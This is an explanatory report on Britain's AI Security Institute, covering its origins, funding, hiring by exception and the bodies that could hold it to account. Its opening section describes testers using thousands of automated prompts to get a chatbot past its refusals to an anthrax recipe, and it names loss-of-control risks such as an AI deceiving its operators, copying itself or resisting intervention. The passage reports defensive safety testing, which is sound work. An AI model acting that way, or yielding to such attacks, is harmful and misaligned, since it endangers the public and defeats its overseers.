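# Government AI security institutes: startup-style bodies inside the state and how they are held to account

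## What an AI security institute is, and what it means to hold one to account

An AI security institute is a government body whose technical specialists test the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, and tell ministers what they find. Britain founded the first, the AI Security Institute (AISI), in 2023 and called it the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The government promised it a further £120 million in October 2026, The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A May 2026 New York Times report, carried by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, listed similar institutes in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan, Singapore and the United States. The American institute was to receive about $10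 million that year.

AISI is best known for pre-deployment testing, which means examining a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before its maker releases it. The company gives AISI access to the unreleased model, and AISI's staff try to find out what it could do for someone with bad intentions (help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a network, for example) and how hard it is to get that help from a model trained to refuse. The New York Times described four AISI experts trying to get past such refusals. They asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it declined. They then ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a recipe. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

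After a test, the team passes its results to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. The evidence for that last step is weaker than for the break-ins, because in this report it comes from Xander Davies, who heads the testing team.

The institute's job goes beyond weapons and hacking. Ministers set out its purpose in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper they presented to Parliament. It lists bias, manipulation and effects on democracy as things to test for, along with "loss of control", meaning the danger that an AI system deceives its operators, copies itself or resists attempts to intervene. The paper also gives the institute two functions besides testing. The first is research into making AI systems safer, which AISI now does in-house and funds through more than £15 million of grants to outside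 teams. The second is sharing information between companies, governments, academics and the public, who otherwise know very different amounts about the same models.

None of this makes AISI a regulator, since it can't license a model, ban one or fine a company. The department wrote in the founding paper that the institute would not label any system "safe", that its evaluations were not a pass/fail test, and that it would hold no responsibility for release decisions. AISI's access to models before release also depends on voluntary agreements with their makers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, an October 2026 report. A food inspector can enter a restaurant unannounced and close the kitchen if it is dangerous enough. AISI is more like an inspector whom the owner has invited in. She can tell the owner, and perhaps the council,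 what is wrong, but the owner decides whether to open.

AISI has little power, but it still needs watching because people rely on its judgement. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and withheld it from the public, AISI was the only government body outside America to get access for safety testing, and security experts widely cited the findings it released six days later. If AISI overlooks a danger, ministers may be wrongly reassured, and outsiders would struggle to notice the mistake. The department argued in 2023 that only governments can run tests that bear on national security, because such tests need very sensitive knowledge. In the same passage, it promised "publicly accountable evaluations".

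### AISI's four stages

- April 2023: the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the Technology Secretary announce the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial £100 million.
- November 2023: the government turns the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, with the taskforce's research team as its core. Work on using AI in public services stays behind in the department.
- February 2025: a Labour government renames it the AI Security Institute. The Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, says that its work "won't change". TechRadar, in *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, reads the new name as a shift towards cyberattacks, weapons and crime and away from misinformation and the effects of AI on society.
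- July 2026: a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, breaks up the science and technology department, and responsibility for AISI moves to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

The July 2026 changes also created a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which is separate from the 2023 taskforce. It drives AI strategy and adoption, as Tech.eu reported in *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026).

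### What counts as accountability

Governments like to call themselves accountable, and the word can mean almost anything. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University, likened the concept to a dustbin full of good intentions. He proposed a narrower definition that an observer can check against the facts. On his definition, a person or body (the actor) is accountable to somebody else (the forum) if it has to tell the forum what it did and defend it. The forum can then question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences.

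Suppose that AISI tests a model and finds nothing alarming, but after release the model proves very good at helping criminals break into hospitals. AISI is the actor, and the forum might be a committee of MPs. Bovens's definition requires that someone be obliged to explain to the committee how AISI tested the model and why it missed the problem. A voluntary blog post would not be enough. The committee must be able to ask further questions and say that the answers aren't good enough. AISI must also face possible consequences, such as a change of leadership or method, or at least public embarrassment.

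Scholars have disagreed about whether the last part, the possibility of consequences, is necessary. Some hold that reporting, debate and judgement are enough, but Bovens argues that without the possibility of a penalty, an actor is merely providing information. Only the possibility is required, so a forum that never punishes anyone can still hold an actor to account. Bovens also prefers "consequences" to "sanctions", because many effective forums have no formal power to punish. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and then leave it to Parliament to press the minister, who presses the head of the agency. Several of the forums that might examine AISI rely on others in this way, so it matters whether everyone in the chain acts.

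Three other things are often mistaken for accountability, most commonly transparency. AISI publishes research and gives away Inspect, its testing software, and a forum can use such material. But publishing doesn't put anyone in a position to demand an answer, which is why Bovens treats openness as only a precondition of accountability.

Control is broader than accountability, which Bovens counts as one form of control, in which people have to explain themselves after the fact. Orders, funding and laws can also steer a body without anyone having to justify anything, as when a minister sets AISI's budget or orders it to drop a line of research.

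Independence causes the most trouble, because people tend to assume that a body must give some of it up in order to be accountable. Madalina Busuioc, in *Accountability, Control and Independence* (2009), argued that this is a confusion. Independence conflicts with control while the work is going on. It doesn't conflict with having to explain the work afterwards. Busuioc, who studied the agencies of the European Union, described three situations that can follow once politicians have handed over a task:

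- The agency decides for itself and answers for the results.
- The parent body keeps interfering, so the agency has little independence whatever its founding documents promise.
- The agency decides for itself and answers to nobody adequately. This is the case people worry about.

Busuioc found real instances of the interference in interviews with agency directors and board members. One board member called the European Commission's indirect influence "rather unlimited". Busuioc presented the interviews as a check on whether the scheme was plausible, and they don't show how common each situation is.

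The scheme needs adjusting for AISI, which sits inside a department rather than being a separate legal body at arm's length from ministers. On paper it belongs with the controlled agencies, but in practice that is less certain. Busuioc notes that specialists usually know more than the people who delegated work to them, and that actual autonomy can be greater or less than formal autonomy. A minister who can't tell a good test of a frontier model from a bad one may control AISI's budget and press releases but have very little influence over its scientific judgement.

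Busuioc also suggests that gaps in accountability matter less where an agency is under tight control, since it has little discretion to abuse. That is right about the agency, but if a minister steers AISI, someone has to be able to question the minister.

### Who could hold AISI to account

Bovens describes a "problem of many eyes", in which public bodies answer to several forums at once, and each forum wants different information and applies its own standard. A unit inside a British department could answer to at least seven.

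- *The minister.* Civil servants are accountable to their minister, though other civil servants manage them and the minister has limited power to dismiss anyone, as the think tank Institute for Government explains in *Ministerial accountability*. So a minister can demand an explanation from AISI's managers and change their instructions. The minister then becomes the actor, with Parliament as the forum. The UK government's *Ministerial Code* states a duty to account to Parliament for the "policies, decisions and actions" of departments and agencies. MPs can put questions and call debates, but even a successful vote of no confidence in one minister has no formal effect, and the Prime Minister decides who goes.
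- *Select committees.* These cross-party groups of MPs or peers can send for "persons, papers and records". They cannot compel a minister to attend, and they mostly depend on goodwill and the threat of bad publicity, according to the Institute for Government's *Select committees*. Only the House as a whole can punish a refusal, as the UK government's *Osmotherly Rules* (2014) point out. Under the same guidance, officials who give evidence do so on behalf of their ministers, which would make it awkward for an AISI scientist to tell MPs that a minister had ignored a finding. Parliament has never formally accepted those rules. Governments have committed themselves to answering every committee report within 60 days, and often take longer.
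- *Auditors.* The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, certifies every department's accounts and has a legal right to information, as the National Audit Office's *Governance of the NAO* sets out. The office can examine whether a department used its money economically, efficiently and effectively, and can go to its documents and staff to find out. It may not question the merits of policy objectives, a limit that the National Audit Office's *The Comptroller and Auditor General's powers* (2016) presents as a protection for its own independence. Auditors could therefore ask whether AISI's tests were worth the money. They could not ask whether Britain should have chosen a tester over a regulator.
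- *The recruitment regulator.* The law requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit after fair and open competition, with some exceptions. The Civil Service Commission, in *Recruitment*, describes how it checks compliance, chairs competitions for many senior posts and hears complaints from anyone who believes a department broke its principles. Its investigations stop there. It won't rescore candidates, and it doesn't deal with internal promotions or security vetting.
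- *Anyone who files an information request.* Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000 a public authority must say whether it holds the information, and then supply it or give reasons for refusing, normally within 20 working days, according to the Information Commissioner's Office. Refusals are common: government figures from December 2019 put them at 40 per cent, report Hanna and Harrison, who add that many people win on appeal to the Commissioner or a tribunal. In Bovens's terms this is mainly transparency. The requester gets documents, with no right to an explanation of what is in them.
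- *The courts.* In judicial review a judge asks whether a public body reached a decision lawfully. The court will not substitute its own view of the right answer, as the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review* makes clear. A judge can quash an unlawful decision or order the government to act, according to the Institute for Government's *Judicial review*. That is the hardest consequence on this list, and probably the one AISI has least reason to fear, because a body that makes no release decisions gives a claimant little to challenge.
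- *The press.* Journalists can demand nothing, but bad publicity is itself a consequence, and Bovens counts the media as an informal forum of growing power. They often work on terms, too. The New York Times described the anthrax test and agreed, for safety reasons, not to name the chatbot that failed it.

AISI describes itself as designed "like a startup in the government", and much of the appeal of that design is speed. The freedoms that make it fast affect accountability differently. Priority access to a public supercomputer lets AISI run more tests without weakening anyone's ability to hold it to account. Appointing a specialist without open competition may bring them in months sooner, but it leaves the Civil Service Commission no competition to check. A promise of confidentiality might persuade a company to hand over its model, but would then limit what MPs or reporters can learn about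 the result. Which of the freedoms that make such an institute fast also weaken someone's ability to get an explanation from it, question it, judge it or make it face consequences?

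## Why Britain built its institute like a startup

AISI grew out of a plan to get Britain using more AI. On 24 April 2023 Rishi Sunak and his Technology Secretary promised £100 million of "initial start-up funding" for a Foundation Model Taskforce. (Foundation models are general-purpose systems such as those behind ChatGPT.) The UK government's announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, set the money aside for infrastructure and for buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers cared about safety too, largely because they thought people wouldn't adopt AI they didn't trust. They said they were modelling the taskforce on the Covid Vaccine Taskforce.

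A month later, on 24 May, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street. The New York Times report carried by The Indian Express traced AISI's origin to that meeting. Sunak recalled them telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace "surprising even to them". But the taskforce already had its funding by then, and according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), the three agreed to work with it.

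The emphasis changed after the meeting. On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. In its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, it now put safety research first and said AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. The meeting may well have caused the change, though the evidence is mostly the order of events and Sunak's memory three years later. In September, when the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce, a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament still described the £100 million as money to help the country adopt safe AI.

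### The Vaccine Taskforce as a model

Ministers promised Hogarth's team the "same agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce. The government had set up the taskforce inside the business department in April 2020 because it doubted that civil servants alone knew enough to secure vaccines quickly. Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor, agreed to chair it on conditions that included a clear mandate, a direct line to the Prime Minister, rapid decisions and a dedicated budget, according to her written statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). In oral evidence to the inquiry, she described the direct line as "worth its weight in gold". She said the business and health departments were at odds, and she expected ministers and officials to interfere if she lacked the Prime Minister's authority.

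The National Audit Office examined the taskforce while it was still buying vaccines. Its *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) shows that a good deal of the taskforce's speed came from quicker spending approvals, which had little to do with having an outside chair. The department cut its investment committee's review of a proposal from four weeks to between seven and nine days. The Treasury let the department spend up to £150 million on a single investment without asking, up from £70 million. Larger deals went to a new panel of four ministers, which approved every vaccine contract. Each proposal still needed a full business case and an assessment by the accounting officer, the senior official who answers to Parliament for a department's money.

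Moving this quickly exposed the government to higher costs and more financial risk. By 8 December 2020 the department had signed five contracts at an expected cost of £2.9 billion, an average of about £580 million each, compared with its June estimate of £294 million. It had agreed to pay £914 million upfront, before the regulator approved any vaccine, and only one contract guaranteed a full refund if the vaccine failed. Four of the five contracts put no limit on what the government might pay if patients successfully sued the manufacturer. The auditors also noted that officials had compared vaccines without a common scoring system, which made the choices harder to check. They did not judge value for money at that stage.

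They also found a gap in accountability. Bingham set the strategy and reported to the Prime Minister, but she was accountable to neither the business department nor the health department. A civil servant took responsibility for the taskforce's performance in June 2020, but nobody settled the specifics of that job until November, after the department had signed four of the five contracts. The UK government later maintained in *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* that formal accountability ran through the usual civil service procedures. Both accounts can be true, because ministers and officials answered for the money while Bingham, who set the direction, answered only to the Prime Minister.

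The team had the equivalent of about 122 full-time staff from the civil service and about 80 from outside, and 38 people had registered at least one conflict of interest. Public Health England, which normally ran vaccination programmes, complained that nobody on the taskforce's senior boards had experience of getting vaccines to patients, and regular senior representation began only in September.

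The taskforce's conduct became a public issue in November 2020, when it emerged that it had agreed to pay £670,000 for public relations consultants. Bingham had reportedly "insisted" on them despite concerns that they duplicated the work of government press officers, according to Civil Service World's *Vaccine task force signs £670,000 deal for PR consultants who 'duplicate' BEIS*. One Labour MP called for her to be sacked. BBC News' *Covid-19* reports that the Business Secretary replied that the taskforce had done "an absolutely brilliant job", and the Health Secretary said that what mattered was the substance of its work. Neither reply explains why the taskforce needed the consultants. MPs could ask, but ministers could easily avoid answering by pointing to the taskforce's success.

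The vaccination programme was a success. The National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022) cites an official estimate that the vaccines may have averted as many as 128,000 deaths by September 2021. By then the programme had £8.3 billion, of which £4.6 billion was for the taskforce. The National Audit Office concluded that the programme had met "stretching and unprecedented targets". Markson (2022) reported in *NAO lauds vaccine rollout but flags staff-fatigue concerns* that it had also been good value for money and under budget so far.

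The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending, questioned the taskforce's director general at a hearing recorded in *Roll out of the COVID:19 vaccine programme* (2022). It published its findings that July in *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccine programme in England* (2022). About Manchester reported that the MPs paid tribute to the taskforce. According to Pulse, they also worried that future buying might be too "narrow", because recent orders had concentrated on two manufacturers of one type of vaccine. When they asked for figures on waste, the government replied that almost 7 million doses had expired, gone to waste or been damaged (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *Nearly 7 million COVID-19 vaccine doses wasted, government figures reveal*). More than 150 million doses had been used. NHS England was responsible for doses once they left the warehouse.

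It is harder to say how much of the success came from the taskforce's design. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, from April 2026, singles out the Vaccine Taskforce for praise, but also credits Britain's existing science and clinical research, the government's willingness to fund vaccines that might fail, and an inventive medicines regulator. A new taskforce couldn't reproduce those conditions by copying the chair and the reporting line.

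### What the founders meant by "startup"

Hogarth called the new body "a start-up inside government" in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report, published in September 2023. He mostly meant that it hired quickly. When he arrived in June, the science and technology department employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join. Eleven weeks later, Hogarth had a small research team, an advisory board and agreements with several outside testing groups.

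"Effective start-ups send regular updates to investors," he wrote in his second report for the Frontier AI Taskforce, in October, and he presented the report as such an update. He also said the team would hold itself accountable by counting its researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI, which had gone from 3 to 50 to 150. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, called this total the "core KPI" (key performance indicator) and put it at 168.

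This is a poor way to hold anyone accountable. Hogarth's team chose the measure and did the counting, and the total rises by a year for every researcher who stays a year, whatever they do. It might show that the taskforce could recruit, which was difficult in 2023, but not that the tests were any good. By May 2024 the progress reports no longer included the measure.

The startup label was better justified in that month's report, the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), because Hogarth listed things the team had made: a first set of published test results, the Inspect testing software and an interim scientific report by an international panel. He called them products and wrote that government could keep pace only if it could "ship fast and iterate". Outsiders could at least read or use the products and form their own view.

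The taskforce worked like a startup but, on paper, had no special legal privileges. A background note to the September 2023 report states that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". The department's top official was its accounting officer, its ministers answered to Parliament, and the usual Treasury controls and conflict-of-interest policy applied.

### The argument for a new kind of body

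Hogarth's reports and the department's founding paper for AISI rest on four premises:

- AI advances faster than government normally works.
- The people who understand it work in companies.
- Only a state can run tests that depend on national security secrets.
- Companies should not mark their own homework.

The rapid pace of AI is the easiest part of the argument to establish. In May 2024 Hogarth wrote that AI agents might one day carry out actions for an attacker rather than supply information. Two years later AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours. It is less clear that an ordinary department is bound to fall behind, because departments can move quickly when ministers want them to. The business department sped up its vaccine decisions by changing its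 own spending limits and procedures, and had already shortened approvals in the same way for Brexit.

Hogarth was right that the department lacked expertise, and he quoted Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as saying there was "no one in the government who could get it right". But not all the experts it lacked worked at companies. Of AISI's three research directors in February 2024, two came from the University of Oxford and one from Google DeepMind. ARC Evals, a non-profit that became one of the taskforce's first partners, had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems before release. The companies did have the models themselves and the computing power to study them, which almost nobody else had. The department's lack of expertise was therefore a reason to hire from outside government, but less of a reason to hire from the industry in particular.

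The national security premise holds for some tests. Knowing state secrets helps testers judge whether a chatbot's recipe for a weapon would work. But the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in the founding paper that tests for dangerous uses would draw heavily on expertise "inside and outside of government", and the taskforce signed up outside partners in biosecurity and cybersecurity. Secrecy is a good reason to have some cleared staff in a public body, but GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, could have housed them without the government building a startup-style body.

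The argument that AI companies should not mark their own homework is the strongest of the four. In 2023 most tests of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and no one outside, including governments, could verify the results. A company with a product to launch has a reason to be lenient. AISI only partly solves this problem, because it needs the company's consent to test an unreleased model and its researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained. The argument supports an inspectorate with legal powers at least as well as it supports a startup-style institute.

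The premises make a good case for a public body with its own scientists and some access to secrets. The case for making it resemble a startup rests on speed and recruitment, and neither requires Parliament or the auditors to scrutinise the body less.

### How AISI differs from an ordinary directorate

A directorate is a standard unit of a British government department. A civil servant called a director runs it and reports through a more senior official to the permanent secretary, the department's top civil servant. Its staff mostly write policy, advise ministers and manage programmes. They usually commission difficult technical work from outside.

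AISI has a director too, but it added a chair from outside the civil service. In 2023 Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, whereas a director would normally reach the Prime Minister only through the department's ministers and senior officials. Direct access to the Prime Minister lets a chair settle disputes that might otherwise delay the work for weeks, but this arrangement also makes it harder to tell who is responsible. If the Prime Minister had told Hogarth to drop a test, the Technology Secretary would still have had to explain the decision to MPs.

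AISI's technical teams are probably the largest practical difference. They design and run tests themselves, so they can spot a weak result and change the method without writing a new contract. The department's ministers and officials can also learn from them directly, though few people elsewhere in government could check their work.

Testing and studying large models takes a lot of computing power. AISI advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, including the national AI Research Resource and its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. An ordinary directorate would have to rent machines or wait its turn. AISI's priority may mean that other researchers wait longer.

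Ordinary directorates also fund outside research, often by commissioning a study or working through a research council, so AISI's grants of £15 million or more are a smaller departure from normal practice. They do give a testing body influence over its critics, because the academics best able to find fault with AISI's methods are also the most likely to apply for its money.

AISI gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, so outside researchers can rerun a published test on a publicly available model and see whether the result holds, whereas a directorate typically publishes a report that readers have to take more or less on trust. Inspect doesn't help outsiders check unpublished work, and AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

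### Money and staff

Published figures for AISI's funding differ widely. AISI puts its funding at £66 million a financial year. A September 2026 opinion piece in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, says the government gave it £240 million in 2025 and puts its annual budget at about £66 million. The New York Times put its total funding at £360 million.

These figures should not be added together, because the £240 million is most likely a multi-year settlement that funds the annual budget. At £66 million a year, it would last about three years and eight months. Adding the taskforce's original £100 million makes £340 million, which is £20 million short of The New York Times's total, and ministers had intended part of that £100 million for public services. The £240 million and the £120 million that ministers promised in October 2026 do add up to exactly £360 million, but the newspaper published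 its figure five months before that promise, so the match is a coincidence unless the October money was already planned. The safest figure for comparisons with other institutes is £66 million a year.

The £1.5 billion of computing is the value of national machines that AISI shares with others, not money it can spend.

AISI's staff has grown quickly. In February 2024 it had 23 technical researchers and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By May it had more than 30. It now claims over 100 technical staff, plus teams for policy, operations and strategy. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in all, so it either rounded down or left out the other teams.

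Salaries probably take up a minority of the £66 million budget. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, and 100 people on that maximum would cost £14.5 million before pensions and taxes, less than a quarter of the total. Unlike a startup's investors, readers will struggle to find out where the rest goes. The 2023 taskforce had no accounts of its own, and its spending went into the whole department's annual accounts.

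### Where the comparison breaks down

A startup's investors can refuse to put in more money, and the company closes if customers don't buy its product. AISI has no customers who would leave if its tests were bad, and its nearest equivalent to investors is ministers. In 2023 the department promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show a continued need for it. That resembles a funding round, except that the department didn't say how need would be measured or who would judge it.

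The Vaccine Taskforce is a better comparison than a startup, but its results were much easier to measure because it bought doses, which anyone could count. Its advisers gave each candidate vaccine only a 5 to 10 per cent chance of working, so it ordered seven, and several of the orders yielded little. The government cancelled the Valneva order and cut the Sanofi and GSK order from 60 million doses to 7.5 million. Auditors could put a price on those losses. An independent medicines regulator also decided whether each vaccine was safe and effective before the public received it. No British regulator checks AISI's findings in that way before ministers rely on them.

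AISI also lacks the buying power that Bingham's team had. The team could offer drug companies billions of pounds in orders, which gave the companies a strong reason to cooperate. AISI has to persuade AI companies that its tests are worth their time.

The Vaccine Taskforce was also temporary. It closed in September 2022, and its remaining work went to the UK Health Security Agency and the Office for Life Sciences. The AI taskforce was barely five months old, by Hogarth's count, when the department declared it a permanent feature of the field. Hogarth later said ministers were doubling down on their "bet". Leaving an official's duties undefined for five months may be forgivable in a pandemic, because the arrangement won't last. Bingham chaired her taskforce for about seven months, but Hogarth was still chairing AISI in 2026, three years after Sunak appointed him.

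## Hiring outside the ordinary civil service rules

AISI can't hire as freely as a startup because its employees are civil servants. Section 10 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* requires a department to select people from outside the civil service "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition".

The Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, explained the terms "open", "fair" and "merit" in its *Recruitment Principles 2018*. "Open" means the department advertises the job publicly and lets anyone apply. "Fair" means it assesses every candidate without bias and against the same published criteria. "Merit" is the most demanding requirement. A panel of at least two people ranks the candidates who could do the job, and the department must offer it to the one ranked first, not just to anyone good enough. The panel's chair writes a record of how it decided.

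Section 12 of the Act lets the Commission waive these requirements where the needs of the civil service justify it. Such appointments, known as appointments by exception, are lawful but usually temporary. Two of the Commission's ten exceptions could fit an AI researcher. Exception 4 covers highly specialist skills that the civil service lacks. Exception 1 covers temporary appointments where the need is too urgent, or the job too short, for a full competition. Both allow appointments of up to two years.

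AISI's published appointments all use Exception 1. This is normal, since departments rarely use Exception 4, which accounted for 5 of the 461 requests in the Civil Service Commission's annual report for 2024–25 (2025), against 180 for Exception 1. The Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) points out that a temporary appointee needs no special skills, because the justification is urgency or short duration. This affects how AISI can defend its hiring, because it usually talks about how rare its experts are, but its legal ground for skipping a competition is that it needs them urgently or only for a short time.

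Departments can make most exceptions themselves. They need the Commission's approval in advance if the job is at director level (Senior Civil Service pay band 2) or if the salary reaches that band's minimum. The Commission's then interim chief executive, Kate Owen, put the minimum at £97,000 in 2024 in *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*. AISI pays many of its specialists more than that, so hiring a research engineer on £105,000 by exception needs the same approval as hiring a director that way.

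### What AISI obtained from the regulator

In 2024 AISI told the Commission that the people it wanted were used to going from application to starting work in about a week. A department can hardly advertise a job, interview a strong field and rank it in that time. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes what followed:

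1. The science and technology department (DSIT) made a business case. It argued that AISI had to set up and work quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that it needed AI skills that it couldn't find elsewhere in government.
2. AISI introduced several technical and behavioural interviews, to reduce the risk of hiring the wrong people.
3. The Commission tried out a class approval, which is advance permission to make a set number of exceptional appointments of a particular kind. AISI could hire a small number of people without asking about each one, provided that it kept to conditions on the type of role and the way it recruited, interviews included.
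4. AISI reported its appointments, and the Commission checked that it had met the conditions.
5. The Commission expanded the pilot and raised DSIT's allowance of exceptions. It gave no figure for the old allowance or the new one.
6. The Commission published the appointments at pay band 2 and above.

The Commission called this "earned autonomy" and has since extended the approach to other organisations. It issued ten class approvals across government in 2024–25. One let the Ministry of Defence bring in Australians who were learning to build and run nuclear-powered submarines.

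The Civil Service Commission normally reviews the case for a particular appointment before the department makes it. Under a class approval, it sets the conditions first and learns who got the job afterwards. The individual check rarely stops an appointment. In 2024–25, departments made 126 new requests for exceptions at pay band 2 or above, and the Commission approved 114 as submitted, approved the other 12 in part and refused none. Officials may well have dropped their weakest cases before submitting them. Even so, AISI probably saved a good deal of time with little loss of oversight.

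AISI is unlikely to hire anyone in a week now. An AI Safety Institute advert for a senior research scientist in August 2024 listed up to two technical tests and four interviews. An AI Security Institute advert from mid-2026, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, lists six stages, from a CV review to an interview with senior leaders. Successful candidates must then pass a criminal record check and basic security clearance.

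AISI advertised the 2024 job publicly, with a closing date and a list of the skills it wanted, but labelled the contract "Temporary (not fair and open)". Outsiders could apply and compete, but the exception freed AISI from having to rank them and appoint the best. An applicant who suspected favouritism could have complained to the department but not to the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, which accepts complaints only about competitions. The Commission did not say how many of AISI's appointments by exception began with a public advert.

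### Fifteen appointments on a public list

Every six months the regulator publishes the senior or highly paid appointments that departments have made under class approvals, along with those under "bulk" approvals, which cover a group of people whom the department has already named. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* for April to September 2025 has 33 entries:

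| Body or programme | Entries | Type | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 15 | Temporary appointment | 24 months |
| Competition and Markets Authority | 12 | Secondment | 5 to 8 months |
| Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office | 4 | Secondment | 24 months |
| Department for Education | 1 | Secondment | 24 months |
| DSIT's digital secondments programme | 1 | Secondment | 6 months |

AISI accounts for nearly half the people on the list and all of the temporary appointments. The other 18 are on secondment, mostly lawyers spending a few months at the competition regulator. They have employers to go back to, whereas AISI's recruits have joined the civil service directly.

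The AISI share may be a little inflated. Six of its 15 entries have a notification date of 24 October 2025, more than three weeks after the period closed, most likely because of late paperwork. Without those six, AISI would have 9 of 27 entries, or a third.

AISI's claim that it needed skills it couldn't find in government is easy to believe for the head of alignment, who leads research into making AI systems do what people intend. It is less obviously true for the two software engineers, the technical programme manager and the chief information security officer, since other parts of government employ such people too. AISI could argue that protecting unreleased models requires a security officer with unusual skills, but the public can't judge that argument because the Commission doesn't publish the business case.

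The six-monthly list also gives an incomplete picture of AISI's hiring. The Commission leaves out appointments below pay band 2, people whose names it has withheld for confidentiality, and anyone who accepted a job but never started. Exceptions that it approves individually go on a separate monthly list. For each person it does include, the Commission gives a name, job title and length of appointment, but not their salary, their previous employer or how AISI found them.

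A small difference in pay can determine whether someone appears at all. A researcher on £95,000 would fall below the 2024 threshold, while one on £105,000 would be over it. For the lower-paid group, the best evidence comes from freedom of information requests. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to one of them disclosed 16 appointments by exception that July and August. The department called the number typical and said many of its recent exceptions were technical staff for AISI. A separate DSIT *Response*, covering 4 July to 19 August, withheld the names of everyone below the senior civil service as personal data. That is reasonable for junior staff, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the people hired had connections to the people who hired them.

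### Pay

Most offers from the AI Security Institute (AISI) fall between £65,000 and £145,000, made up of a base salary and a "technical allowance". At the top level, the allowance (£73,475) is slightly larger than the base (£71,525). The employer's pension contribution of 28.97 per cent applies only to the base, so someone on £145,000 gets about £20,700 a year towards a pension, roughly half of what the same rate would give on the full amount. The allowance evidently counts towards the Commission's approval threshold, because AISI's research engineers are on the Commission's list and their base salaries alone would not reach the threshold.

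These salaries sit outside the government's usual pay framework for digital and technical specialists. AISI's freedom to offer them is separate from its freedom to hire without a competition, and it could keep either one without the other. AISI's April 2026 advert, *Research Scientist, AISI*, offered £85,000 to £135,000, again with a large allowance, for posts that AISI promised to fill by fair and open competition.

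Even the special pay is far below what AI companies offer. The New York Times put the £145,000 ceiling at about $195,000 and reported that many AISI staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages to work there. Even a $2 million package would be about ten times the ceiling. AISI is not catching up either. It advertised £105,000 to £135,000 for its fifth and sixth levels in August 2024, and the range was the same in mid-2026. At the fifth level, the base salary rose and the allowance fell by the same amount.

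AISI therefore has to attract people with something other than money. Its adverts offer access to several companies' models before release, freedom from commercial pressure and a chance to influence government. Some recruits call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't expect to stay.

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised for a director by open competition, at a salary of £100,000 to £162,500 (*Director AISI*). The director shares the leadership of about 200 people with a chief research officer, and could start on a salary £45,000 below that of the best-paid engineers.

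### When the two years end

People AISI appoints by exception have no right to a permanent job afterwards. Under section 10 of the 2010 Act, an exceptional appointment generally doesn't count when someone later applies for another civil service post, so a researcher with two years at AISI has to compete as an outsider. The rules let departments make some temporary appointees permanent without a new open competition, but among people hired under Exception 1, only those in the most junior grades are eligible.

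AISI needs the Civil Service Commission's approval to extend an appointment beyond two years, or to give the same person a new exceptional appointment within 12 months. A class approval can also cover extensions. In 2024–25 departments made 282 requests to extend appointments or let them run past two years, and the Commission approved 257 as submitted and refused six. In practice, a department with a decent case can normally keep someone beyond two years.

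AISI doesn't appear to publish figures on how many of its temporary staff leave, win an extension or get a permanent post. Most of the people on the 2025 list will reach the end of their terms in 2027. Turnover in the whole civil service was 6.9 per cent in 2025–26, according to Civil Service World's *Civil Service Statistics* (2026). A body whose staff all left after exactly two years would lose about half of them every year. AISI's turnover is probably far below that, but it could be several times an ordinary department's even if most staff stayed past two years.

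At least one departure is well documented, though a single case is weak evidence about the others. A research director who joined AISI from Google DeepMind in April 2024 announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving after about two years. He called it his favourite job so far and said he was moving back to California for family reasons. He planned to start a non-profit research organisation there.

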